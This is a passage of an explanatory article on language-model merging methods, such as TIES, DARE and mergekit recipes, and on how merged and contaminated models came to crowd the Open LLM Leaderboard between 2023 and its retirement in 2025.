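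| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Task vector B | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.05 | −0.1 |
| Average | 0.7 | −0.05 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 1.4 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| A after trimming | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| TIES | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The two models agree on the first weight, so averaging and TIES both give 0.7. Adding the vectors gives 1.4, a larger change than in either model. For the second weight, averaging −0.5 and 0.4 gives −0.05, so both changes almost disappear. TIES elects the negative sign, because −0.5 is slightly larger in size than 0.4, and keeps A's change in full. But this leaves the weight 0.9 away from B's value, compared with 0.45 under averaging. The third and fourth weights return to the parent's values because TIES trimmed those changes.

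TIES also moves the model further overall. Its vector has a length of 0.86, compared with 0.71 for the average, because averaging causes more cancellation.

DARE ("drop and rescale") randomly sets each change in a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining changes by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, vector A might become (1.6, 0, 0, 0.6). The expected value of each change stays the same, and many of the random errors cancel because each layer adds up thousands of products. Yu and colleagues could remove 90 per cent of the changes, and sometimes 99 per cent, without affecting the fine-tuned models' abilities.

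Thinning the vectors this way makes them collide less often. At p = 0.9, two models both keep their change to a given weight only 1 per cent of the time. DARE prepares the task vectors, and another method, such as TIES in DARE-TIES, then combines them. Yu and colleagues report that one of their merges ranked first among 7-billion-parameter models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

### Stacked layers and automated searches

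A "frankenmerge" copies whole layers from one or more models and stacks them into a model with more layers, without averaging any weights. Goliath-120b, for example, combines layers from two fine-tunes of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Stacking can work because each layer in these models adds a correction to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them, so a later layer can often still use the result. But the layers don't fit together perfectly where they are joined, and the larger model needs more memory and computation.

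To build SOLAR-10.7B, the Korean company Upstage took two copies of a 32-layer model, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and stacked the remaining 48. It then trained the stacked model further, so SOLAR is not purely a merge.

Another approach keeps some of the parents' layers separate within one model. In *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*, Fanì and Ersoy (2026) average the experts' attention layers, which relate the tokens in a text to one another. They keep each expert's other main layers, which tend to be more specialised, and add a router that sends each token to one expert's layers. They use a formula to calculate the router's weights in a single step from sample text labelled by subject. On a set of reasoning tasks, the combined model averaged 104 per cent of the performance of each task's expert. It needs more memory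 than any one expert because it contains all their specialised layers.

All these methods have settings, such as the share of changes to keep, the order of the layers, or λ. Most people choose them by trial and error. Akiba and colleagues automated the process in 2024 with an evolutionary search. The program creates many merges with different settings, scores each on test questions, makes variations of the best ones, and repeats. It can vary how the weights are mixed, the path that data take through the layers, or both. The team used it to make EvoLLM-JP, a Japanese model. The search does not train any weights, but it selects for high scores, so the final settings may suit the particular questions used in the search.

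### Mergekit

Most people who merge language models use mergekit, a free program from the American company Arcee. The user writes a short text file, called a recipe, that names the models, the method and its settings. A recipe for merging Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2 could look like this:

```
merge_method: ties
base_model: meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf
models:
  - model: epfl-llm/meditron-7b
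    parameters: {density: 0.5, weight: 1.0}
  - model: meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf
    parameters: {density: 0.5, weight: 1.0}
parameters:
  normalize: true
dtype: bfloat16
```

The "base_model" line specifies the shared parent, "density" sets the share of changes that TIES keeps, and "weight" scales each model's contribution. With "normalize" on, the program divides the weighted sum by the total of the weights to get an average. Users can apply different settings to different layers.

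Mergekit loads only the grids of weights it needs for the current step, so it can run on a laptop with little memory and no GPU. A web version on the Hub also uploads the finished model. Recipes are easy to copy and alter, and people have used the program to make thousands of models, many of which appeared on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

Goddard and colleagues merged these two models with four methods. The first three columns of the table are medical tests and the others are general ones.

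| Model | USMLE | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | ARC Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 35.90 | 35.45 | 73.40 | 44.20 | 55.40 | 46.37 |
| Meditron-7B | 38.40 | 24.07 | 71.40 | 40.20 | 54.50 | 33.06 |
| Linear | 39.10 | 36.65 | 75.60 | 46.76 | 58.66 | 48.44 |
| SLERP | 39.20 | 36.91 | 75.60 | 46.84 | 58.67 | 47.97 |
| TIES | 38.73 | 32.27 | 75.60 | 45.05 | 58.23 | 45.03 |
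| DARE-TIES | 36.37 | 27.56 | 72.20 | 42.92 | 54.79 | 41.17 |

The linear and SLERP merges beat both parents on every test, and their scores are almost identical. TIES beat both parents on four of the six tests, and DARE-TIES on none. The paper claims that all the merges outperformed Meditron on the medical tests, but DARE-TIES scored two points lower than Meditron on US medical licensing exam questions. Some of the gains are under one point and come without error margins, so this is modest evidence from one pair of models.

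### Experts with separate tasks

The papers that introduced task arithmetic and TIES mostly tested them on models trained for clearly different tasks. Ilharco and colleagues used eight image models, each trained for one task, such as identifying cars, textures or satellite photographs. They measured a merged model's accuracy on each task as a percentage of the accuracy of the model trained for that task. Merges of two models averaged 98.9 per cent, and the best merge of all eight reached 91.2 per cent.

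Gains from public language models were smaller. Ilharco and colleagues searched the Hub for models compatible with their own fine-tunes of T5-base and found 427. For each of four language tasks, they added the task vector that helped most on held-out data, which raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

Yadav and colleagues compared merged models with separate specialist models and with a single model trained on all the tasks together. T5 is a language model, and ViT-L/14 is an image model.

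| Approach | T5-base, 7 tasks | T5-large, 7 tasks | ViT-L/14, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 82.8 | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on all tasks | 83.6 | 88.1 | 93.5 |
| Average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.2 | 73.3 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 73.9 | 76.9 | 86.0 |

TIES was the best of these merging methods, but it scored 8 to 12 points below the separate models. Part of the difficulty is choosing the right sign. In another experiment with eleven tasks, TIES scored 66.4. Taking the signs from a model trained on all eleven raised the score to 72.0, close to that model's own 73.1. Someone who merges models because they cannot train on all the tasks would not have those signs.

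Khan and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 with four specialised versions of Laya. One could ignore misleading instructions hidden in a text, and another could handle long passages of filler. They measured how much of each version's improvement remained in the merged model.

| Method | Share of specialists' gains kept | Change in general accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the four | 52% | +1.7 points |
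| Full sum (λ = 1) | 42% | −9.0 points |
| TIES | 64% | +1.5 points |
| Joint training, two runs | 120% and 116% | +0.3 and +0.9 points |

DARE did not repair the damage from the full sum. The advantage of TIES over averaging is uncertain, because using another training run of just one specialist could change the average's result by up to 8 points. Joint training did much better than any merge. It was also easy here, because the team had all the data and could retrain Laya in about five minutes on a consumer GPU. People who merge models from the Hub usually don't have the data those models were trained on. Laya does not generate text, and its test data were synthetic, so the exact percentages may not carry over to chat models.

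### Merging whatever is on the Hub

People who merge public models often combine fine-tunes that overlap or conflict. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested this using twelve public fine-tunes of each of four models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. The fine-tunes included models for finance, Italian, home automation and judging business pitches, as well as several altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests.

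For each parent, the team drew random groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 fine-tunes, with 15 groups of each size, and also merged all twelve. They tested every merge on sixteen benchmarks, using six methods. Besides task arithmetic and TIES, these included Model Stock, which chooses a point between the parent and the average of the fine-tunes:

θ = t · θ_avg + (1 − t) · θ₀, where t = Nc / (1 + (N − 1)c)

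N is the number of fine-tunes, and c is the cosine of the typical angle between them. The merged model is close to the average of the fine-tunes when they point in similar directions (c near 1) and stays close to the parent when they are nearly perpendicular (c near 0).

The remaining three methods split each grid of changes into independent directions, ordered by strength. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions from each model and makes them perpendicular. Iso-C gives all the directions in the combined update equal strength. Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker directions, and the team tried it with both task arithmetic and TIES. The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to the parent, in percentage points.

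| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.31 | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Only task arithmetic gave consistent, noticeable gains. Every task-arithmetic merge of six or more models beat its parent, but only about half of the two-model merges did. TIES and Model Stock hardly changed anything. TSV-Merge and Iso-C made the merged models worse, and the harm grew as more models were added. Adding Subspace Boosting to task arithmetic hurt small merges and gave large ones little further benefit.

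The best gains were only about one point, but they are more notable because the individual fine-tunes scored on average 1.11 points below their parents, and only a quarter scored above them. Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best single fine-tune for three of the four parents. That comparison is unreliable, because the paper's own figures show that 75 per cent of the individual Qwen3 4B fine-tunes scored above the supposed best one.

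The settings affect how to read the ranking of methods. The team ran task arithmetic, the winning method, in mergekit with normalization on, which in practice made it a plain average of the fine-tunes. With normalization off, accuracy fell quickly as λ increased. They ran TIES with λ = 0.1, because higher values lowered its accuracy, and kept only the largest 10 per cent of changes. Such a small λ kept the merged model close to the parent, so a large gain was unlikely. The team also chose the settings using the same benchmarks they reported results on.

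The task vectors were nearly perpendicular, which helps explain why averaging did well. The average of twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length is 29 per cent as long as each one, so averaging produces a model closer to the parent than a typical fine-tune is. It shrinks changes unique to one fine-tune but keeps any that the fine-tunes share. TIES limits this shrinkage, as the second weight in the worked example shows. That helps if the large changes represent separate skills, but it can preserve harmful changes if the models are a random assortment. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the models several times further from their parents than the other methods did, which fits their large losses.

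Hitit and colleagues attribute the gains to complementary knowledge in the fine-tunes. Averaging may instead mainly remove damage in the individual fine-tunes. Testing a single fine-tune with its changes shrunk as much as averaging shrinks them would help separate the two explanations.

The team also merged models fine-tuned for different subjects, using three mathematics and three medical fine-tunes of each of the two Qwen3 parents. Merges of all six performed about as well on each subject as merges of only the three relevant models, though some of the more complex methods did worse on the smaller parent. This supports the idea that separate tasks interfere less. But the test only compared merges with each other, so it does not show how much worse they performed than the original specialist models.

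### Behaviour and internal representations

Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, examined both merged models' benchmark answers and the information inside the models. They merged the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with its mathematics version and, separately, with its coding version, using linear averaging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES.

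On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the merged models mostly scored between their two parents. SLERP did best, followed by linear averaging and task arithmetic. TIES and DARE-TIES did worst and often scored below both parents. Sigrist and Waldis had expected the opposite order. They suggest that the simpler methods better preserve the geometric relationships among the weights, but they did not test this explanation directly.

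They studied the models' internal representations by training simple classifiers to predict linguistic properties from the numbers in each model's last layer. If a classifier succeeds, the layer must contain information about that property. They used more than 160 of these tests, covering areas such as word structure, sentence structure and meaning. The merged models often did better than both parents on these tests, especially on word and sentence structure, and especially when one parent was the mathematics model.

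The rankings from the two kinds of test were only weakly correlated. A classifier can detect information that the model does not use when it writes an answer, so richer representations do not necessarily improve performance. The result suggests that merging can preserve or even combine some of what the parents learned while disrupting the steps that turn that knowledge into correct answers.

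## How did merged models fill the Open LLM Leaderboard?

From 2023 to March 2025, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard tested Hub users' models for free. Merging also cost almost nothing, so users merged the highest-ranked models, submitted the results, and used the best of those in further merges. By the end of 2023, merges and fine-tunes of small models held many of the top places, ranking above models several times their size. Some of their ancestors had been trained on the leaderboard's test questions, which were public, and often nobody could tell how far this contamination had spread.

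### Free tests for any submitted model

Hugging Face built the leaderboard after its researchers tried to compare published models and found it nearly impossible. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports that developers published scores without the code behind them, often using prompts that gave their own model the best chance. The researchers wanted to give every model the same questions in the same order. Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*, an interview with lead maintainer Clémentine Fourrier, dates the launch to summer 2023.

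Submitted models joined a queue, and Hugging Face usually tested them in order of submission. It ran the tests in spare time on its research cluster, using a fixed version of the Harness, an open-source testing program from the research group EleutherAI. People still argued about the scores. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* discusses an early dispute, in which users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower on MMLU on the leaderboard than in Meta's paper.

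The site displayed scores on four tests at that point: MMLU, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most likely continuation of a short scene. TruthfulQA contains questions that some people would answer with a common misconception. Hugging Face later added Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The site ranked models by their average score.

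One user in *Brainstorming*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion pages, listed how much higher the best fine-tune of Mistral 7B scored than the original model on each test.

| Test | Best gain over Mistral 7B, in points |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 30.6 |
| ARC | 13.1 |
| HellaSwag | 5.1 |
| Winogrande | 4.2 |
| MMLU | 1.1 |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for about three quarters of the total. Each row may come from a different model, so the total does not describe any single one. A large gain does not prove that test questions leaked, since training on maths problems can improve a model's maths. But a developer trying to climb the ranking could gain far more on these two tests than on the other four.

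The leaderboard had more than 2 million visitors in the ten months before June 2024 and about 300,000 monthly users, according to a Hugging Face post. *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again* (Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of that post, mentions two main uses: finding good models, and testing one's own work and earning public recognition for it. The first version of the leaderboard evaluated more than 7,500 models, and Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still holds a results table with about 7,260 rows. Fourrier puts the total for both versions at 11,000 models.

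### From one top model to the next

Most of the merges that worried users had 7 billion parameters and descended from Mistral 7B, so they had the common ancestry that merging requires. The process that brought them to the top had four steps:

1. A developer fine-tunes a model on a public dataset that contains some of the test questions, perhaps without knowing it. The model scores well.
2. Another user sees the model near the top of the list and merges it with a second high-ranking model, at almost no cost.
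3. The user submits the merge, and Hugging Face tests it for free. If the score is disappointing, the user can change the settings and submit another version.
4. A merge that scores slightly higher than its parents joins them at the top, where other people find it and use it in their own merges.

Some users added a round of DPO between merges. One tester complained in ajibawa-2023's *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models* that people were publishing versions 1, 2 and 3 within days of each other to gain a fraction of a point.

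Users already knew how test questions could get into training data. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, natolambert had warned the maintainers that UltraFeedback, a dataset used to train Hugging Face's own Zephyr, contained TruthfulQA prompts. The maintainers asked for a list of affected models and later closed the report for inactivity. In December 2023, the thread *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* raised the problem again and identified the same flaw in a second dataset, Nectar.

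The Hub user HDiffusion then checked the top 20 models and found ten whose recorded ancestry led to one of the two datasets. HDiffusion cleared two of them, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct and a fine-tune of it, because Upstage had used a cleaned copy of UltraFeedback. The other eight all traced back to LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, which its maker had trained on Nectar. HDiffusion relied on memory for two of the eight because their pages had already disappeared from the Hub. So up to eight of the top 20 places may have depended on a single fine-tuning run.

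These models' scores seemed too high for their size. Phil337, a hobbyist who tested many of them, pointed out that 7-billion-parameter merges with averages near 75 ranked above Mixtral Instruct, a much larger Mistral AI model that averaged 72.6. He reported that Mixtral answered most of his hard questions correctly, while the small models got nearly all of them wrong. In *Discussion thread*, a page about ways to detect contamination, he suggested that merging adds together the parents' contamination. He argued that if two models each gain 1.5 points on TruthfulQA from leaked questions, their merge gains nearly 3.

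Nobody in the thread tested this theory, and there is little reason to expect it to be true, because averaging two models that share a leak should preserve the leak's effect but not double it. Scores could also have gradually risen simply because people kept the highest-scoring merges and discarded the others.

### Automerger

Maxime Labonne, who also wrote popular guides to merging, automated the whole process with a program called automerger. It picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20, regardless of their strengths or training data. It then merged them using either SLERP (probability 0.4) or DARE-TIES (probability 0.6), with the same settings every time. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and each pair could be merged by either method, so a single day's top 20 could supply hundreds of recipes.

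*A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* examines 110 of the resulting models, 61 made with SLERP and 49 with DARE-TIES. At the stated probabilities, we would expect about 44 SLERP merges. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, so either the sample omits some of the DARE-TIES merges or the probabilities were different for part of the time.

The five most common base models account for 47 of the 110 merges:

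| Base model | Merges |
|---|---|
| StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp | 14 |
| Experiment26-7B | 10 |
| experiment26-truthy-iter-0 | 9 |
| yam-jom-7B | 7 |
| Experiment24-7B | 7 |

Judging by their names, the first of these models is itself a SLERP merge and the third probably came from the second. Automerger was therefore often combining closely related models.

The scores in the analysis come from another site, which used TruthfulQA and three groups of other tests called GPT4All, AGIEval and BigBench. Merges with higher TruthfulQA scores tended to do worse on the others, most clearly on GPT4All, which includes HellaSwag and Winogrande. This would fit models that had gained on TruthfulQA without becoming more capable in general. It could also result from automerger choosing its ingredients from the top 20, since a model that was weak on other tests needed a high TruthfulQA score to get in.

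SLERP and DARE-TIES produced similar results. DARE-TIES produced slightly more models with very low scores, even when base models used by only one of the methods were excluded. The sample is small and covers only merges of two models.

yam-peleg, who made two of the five most-used models, had doubts about his own scores. He asked Hugging Face to hide his models while he investigated them, because users had reported problems (*Requested to temporary hide the models from the leaderboard*). One tester who had spent hours with a model from the series doubted that yam-peleg had contaminated it on purpose. But the tester had noticed that it kept defending its factual errors, and wondered whether this tendency was raising its TruthfulQA score. The maintainers asked yam-peleg for the files that recorded his submissions, and closed one of his requests for inactivity when they did not receive them.

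### Marcoroni-7B-v3 and its relatives

The longest dispute over a single family of models began with una-cybertron-7b-v2, by the Hub user fblgit. Users reconstructed the family's history in the comments under Hugging Face's *Announcement*, a notice about mislabelled merges. Someone merged una-cybertron with MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a maths model, to make MetaMath-Cybertron. Merging that model with Starling-LM-7B-alpha produced MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling. The account AIDC-ai-business then trained this second merge with DPO and published the result as Marcoroni-7B-v3.

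Marcoroni scored well, and other users quickly merged it into their own models. In early 2024, rishiraj argued in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* that the maintainers had overlooked a contaminated model and that its descendants now filled the leaderboard. The maintainers had confirmed much less than the commenters claimed.

| Model | Origin | Action by the maintainers | Claim by commenters |
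|---|---|---|---|
| una-cybertron-7b-v2 | Published by fblgit | No flag, though they flagged a version 3 | Versions 2 and 3 shared a dataset |
| MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | Two successive merges, starting from una-cybertron-7b-v2 | No flag mentioned | Contaminated through una-cybertron |
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | DPO on MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | No flag before it disappeared from the Hub | Contaminated with TruthfulQA and GSM8K |
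| v1olet_marcoroni-go-bruins-merge-7B | Merge of Marcoroni-7B-v3 and go-bruins-v2 | Flagged | Contaminated through its parents |
| Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B | Labonne's models, several generations after Marcoroni | No flag at the time of the discussion | Contaminated through Marcoroni |

The flag on the v1olet merge is in a list that Habib, another maintainer, kept in the leaderboard's code. The entry refers to the December thread on UltraFeedback and Nectar. The flag does not prove anything about Marcoroni, because the v1olet merge had another parent, and Starling, one of the family's ancestors, had been trained on Nectar.

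The evidence against Marcoroni was indirect. Phil337 noted that it scored about five points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it came from, which he considered impossible without leaked questions. But preference training can also change TruthfulQA scores without a leak, and nobody had seen the training data. HDiffusion remarked that Marcoroni's removal from the Hub also looked bad. However, when rishiraj suggested that the maintainers had flagged the second version of una-cybertron, HDiffusion corrected him and told him to be careful with accusations.

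If Marcoroni was contaminated, the problem had spread through several generations of models. One commenter traced the lineage from Marcoroni through Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1, Marcoro14-7B-slerp and a fine-tune of that model to Labonne's Beagle14-7B. Marcoroni was also one of the two parents of LeoScorpius-7B, from which the Nectar-trained model in HDiffusion's list descended. Another commenter estimated that contamination from all sources might affect hundreds of models.

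Labonne wrote that he was embarrassed to have accidentally spread contaminated models. He wanted the maintainers to flag all the affected models, including his own, and he had begun to rebuild what he called the "merge pyramid" from cleaner parents. But he thought the current merges seemed to perform better than the uncontaminated models, so he wanted them hidden from the default ranking but left on the Hub.

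fblgit called the search for contaminated models a witch hunt. A few leaked maths problems could not raise a model's ARC score by two points, he argued, so part of the improvement had to be real. If Hugging Face flagged Intel's neural-chat model, which other users suspected, it would have to flag all of the top 50 small models as well. He proposed replacing GSM8K and retesting everyone. fblgit had an obvious interest in the outcome as the author of una-cybertron, but Labonne agreed that both GSM8K and TruthfulQA had become useless as tests.

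Fourrier considered it a problem of missing information, because people had adopted a high-scoring model almost at once without knowing how its makers had produced it. She said the maintainers did not usually flag deleted models, since these no longer appeared in the ranking, and had to check each reported model by hand. Models derived from Marcoroni therefore stayed in the ranking unless someone reported each one.

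### Testing for contamination

After HDiffusion published the list of ten models, Habib tested the suspected models and announced that they were contaminated with at least TruthfulQA. He said he would flag them and that the leaderboard would hide flagged models by default. The test compares how a model and a reference model respond to the benchmark's text. It produces a score between 0 and 1, and higher scores suggest contamination. Users wanted every model card to name the parent model partly because the test needs a reference model.

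Other users then tried to reproduce the maintainers' TruthfulQA score of 0.96 for trinity-v1, one of the flagged merges. One user tried all day and never got above 0.75. Another, Yeyito, used the original Mistral 7B as the reference model and got only 0.35.

The 0.95 that Yeyito got for trinity-v1 on GSM8K is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost every fine-tune of Mistral produced unusual GSM8K results, and the original Mistral 7B scored 0.91 when Yeyito used a Llama model as the reference. The result evidently depended heavily on the choice of reference model. One researcher in the thread warned that the method could produce many false positives, because its inventors had tested it on equal numbers of contaminated and clean examples, while real collections might be mostly clean.

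Testing every model for contamination was also impractical, because it required the probabilities each model had assigned to its answers, which the leaderboard had not saved. In January 2024 Fourrier wrote that the maintainers were still discussing what to count as contamination. She thought that rephrased questions probably did not count, but that questions changed only by spelling out abbreviations probably did. She did not expect a quick solution.

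A flagged model could still be good. Several people in the December thread preferred go-bruins-v2.1.1, a flagged merge, to any other model of its size for stories, humour or role-play. Fourrier told one of them that the flag concerned the scores, so leaked maths questions hardly mattered for such uses.

### The "merge" label

Developers who had trained their own models were also unhappy about the ranking. ajibawa-2023 asked for a separate leaderboard for merges, because a fine-tune that took a lot of effort soon ranked below somebody's merge of it. Fourrier declined because some merges were high quality, but offered a category that visitors could filter. The company's machine-learning librarian introduced a "merge" tag for model cards and added it to many models himself. The leaderboard later hid models with the tag by default.

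This gave people a reason to remove the tag, and some did. Hugging Face responded with an automatic check that flagged untagged models it identified as merges. Owners could clear the flag just by adding the tag to the model card, because the site reread the cards every hour when it rebuilt the ranking. The check missed about 40 merges, which Fourrier flagged by hand after users reported them.

The filter also flagged models that were not merges. One developer had fine-tuned the original Yi-34B with an adapter and then added the adapter to the model's weights, a routine step also called merging. He had to show the adapter and the dataset to argue that his model was not a merge of different models. Fourrier admitted that the filter was somewhat aggressive.

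Part of the trouble was that people disagreed about what a merge is. Fourrier's definition covered models that combine several others without keeping their separate weights. This had some awkward consequences:

- A fine-tune of a merge still counted as a merge. Otherwise anyone could have removed the label with a little extra training.
- A mixture-of-experts model built from several fine-tunes did not count, because it keeps their weights separate, unless one of the fine-tunes was itself a merge. Such models got their own "moe" tag.
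- A frankenmerge that repeats the layers of a single model did not count either, even if its maker had used mergekit.

The owner of two mixture-of-experts models demanded an apology for the flags on them. He argued that he had trained each expert separately, so his models should no longer be labeled based on the merged models he had started from. He eventually accepted both tags. A visitor complained of the opposite problem, saying he still saw a long list of mixtures made with mergekit after selecting pretrained models and turning off merges.

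The leaderboard hid merges by default, which bothered the people who made them. In *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, gate369 wrote of having reached first place several times without most visitors seeing it, and argued that grouping merges with flagged and deleted models made an ordinary technique look disreputable. Fourrier answered that it was almost impossible to see a merge's history clearly. The leaderboard contained merges of merges of deleted models, and after several rounds of merging and training, their scores often failed to carry over to actual use.

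Hugging Face also began to reject leaderboard submissions without a model card or a licence tag. It still could not make people name their parent models or training data, as Fourrier acknowledged in reply to rishiraj. A user in the *Brainstorming* thread warned that if Hugging Face flagged only models with public datasets, dishonest developers would keep their data secret.

The labels were still unreliable in late 2024. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit, who made una-cybertron, reported that models with "merged" in their own descriptions were listed as non-merges. He gave a 32-billion-parameter derivative of Qwen as an example and said there were more in the top 50. A maintainer promised to flag any merges they could confirm. fblgit, who had protested against flags a year earlier, replied that the Qwen derivative was not contaminated and only needed the right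 label.

### The second set of tests

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests. The best models had reached human-level scores on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and training sets had included material from GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Some of the tests also contained errors. GSM8K, for example, cut off answers at the first colon, which penalised models that wrote long explanations.

| New test | What it contains |
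|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | A revised, harder MMLU with ten options per question |
| GPQA | Science questions by specialists, hard for people outside the field |
| MuSR | Puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries |
| MATH, level 5 | The hardest problems from school mathematics competitions |
| IFEval | Instructions with checkable results, such as including a certain word |
| BBH | 23 difficult tasks in reasoning, language and general knowledge |

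Fourrier and colleagues chose several of these tests because contamination seemed unlikely. MMLU-Pro and MuSR were new, and users had to request access to GPQA. The team left out tests that need a second model to judge the answers, because the cluster could not handle the extra work.

The method of scoring changed too. On a question with two options, a model that guesses is right half the time, so the new leaderboard treated the expected score from guessing as zero:

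adjusted score = 100 × (raw score − guessing score) / (100 − guessing score)

Suppose model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a test with two options, while model B scores 10 and 40. A ranks higher on the raw averages, 26 to 25. After the adjustment, A's scores become 0 and 4, and B's become 10 and 0 if a result below guessing counts as zero. B then ranks higher, with an average of 5 to A's 2.

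Hugging Face also wanted to spend less computing time on models that few people used. Registered users could now vote for models to be tested, and the maintainers compiled a list of "maintainer's choice" models to test first. Some of the top models on the old leaderboard had gone through more than 20 successive fine-tuning and merging steps. Fourrier and colleagues gave three reasons for caution: makers could lose track of how their models were made, parent models could pass on contamination unnoticed, and choosing parent models by their results on a benchmark seemed to improve results on that benchmark without making the new model better in practice. They added that the last point needed more research.

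The second leaderboard recorded more about each model's ancestry. Fourrier had earlier wished for a number showing how many steps a model was from its pretrained ancestor. The leaderboard's results table, in a copy on the Hugging Face site, has a column for the base model and one called "Generation", with values from 0 to 10.

### First place with repeated layers

Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct led the new ranking at its launch with an average of 43.02. Soon afterwards, RYS-XLarge, made by the Munich researcher David Noel Ng, took first place with 44.75. Ng's *LLM Neuroanatomy* (2026) explains how he reached the top without changing any weights.

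Ng took an existing fine-tune of Qwen2-72B and repeated some of its layers, so that text passes through the same weights twice. The result, a frankenmerge of one model with itself, had 78 billion parameters, but Ng used no new training data to make it. Because it was made from only one model, it was not a merge under Fourrier's definition, and the filter for merges would not have hidden it.

The improvement over the original fine-tune was modest, with a reported gain of 2.6 per cent, or about 1.1 points on the average. MuSR rose by about 3.6 points and MATH by about 2.9, while IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by about 1.7. Repeating layers cannot add leaked questions to a model, so new contamination does not explain the gains, but the layers might still have carried contamination from the earlier fine-tuning.

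Even with harder tests, people kept building on whichever model was in first place, as they had with the top merges on the first leaderboard. The developer of the fine-tune that Ng had started from trained Ng's RYS-XLarge further, and the resulting model overtook it. For a time, the four highest-ranked models all used Ng's method.

### Rescoring and closure

In early 2025 the maintainers discovered that the mathematics scores were wrong for many models. Each model had to finish its answer with a fixed sentence that began "Final answer is". If a model used different wording, the scoring software often failed to find the answer and marked it wrong. The software also misread some notation, such as intervals and matrices, and did not accept 0.333333 as equal to 1/3.

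*Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face replaced the software that scored mathematics answers and rescored all 3,751 models submitted since June 2024. The models gained an average of 61 correct answers out of 1,324, or 4.66 points. Since mathematics was one of six tests, this added a little under 0.8 points to the average model's overall score. Some families gained much more. Qwen models more than doubled their mathematics scores, and DeepSeek models, which usually put the final answer in a box, almost tripled theirs.

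The top four models kept their places, but many others moved, some by 200 places or more. Qwen derivatives rose in both the mathematics and overall rankings. So for about eight months, a model's rank had depended partly on whether it ended its answers with the expected sentence. Anyone who chose models to merge by rank during that time was also selecting for that ending.

Meanwhile, the leaderboard's evaluations were falling behind submissions. In *Are no models being evaluated due to the lighteval/MATH-Hard dataset being unavailable?*, T145 asked why the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3 was missing. A maintainer replied that evaluations were taking longer because the cluster was full.

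On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw announced on the Hub that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead". In the post, burtenshaw argued that sharing evaluation among several groups was more sustainable than relying on one company to evaluate every language model. The recommended leaderboards, run by other groups, included the vote-based Chatbot Arena and GAIA, which tests models that carry out tasks with tools. The retired leaderboard's results remain available as an archive.

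One user replied that the closure was a serious mistake. He wrote that the other sites mostly listed models from established companies, while this one let independent developers compare their own training with the official figures, which they often beat. He would have kept it running with new test questions every few months, and moved the largest models to a separate, perhaps paid, leaderboard because they used so much computing time.

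## What does a high leaderboard rank show about a model?

A high rank shows that a model scored well on one set of questions under one scoring rule. People often take it to mean that the model will do well on their own work. The score can overstate how well the model will do on other tasks if the test questions were in its training data (contamination), if the developer tuned the model to the test's format, or if somebody picked the best result from many tries.

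A model can rank high for reasons other than ability. The Open LLM Leaderboard's maintainers found contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, in several top merges. Developers can also tune a model to a test's answer format. For example, a developer could have trained a model to end every solution with the sentence that the leaderboard's software looked for, and gained points without improving the model's mathematics. Selection can raise the top score even without leaked questions or special training, because if people test enough equally good models, one will score higher by chance.

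New questions help tell these causes apart. If a score drops on new questions in the same format, contamination or selection probably inflated the original score. If it drops only when the format changes, the developer probably tuned the model to the format.

### The best of many tries

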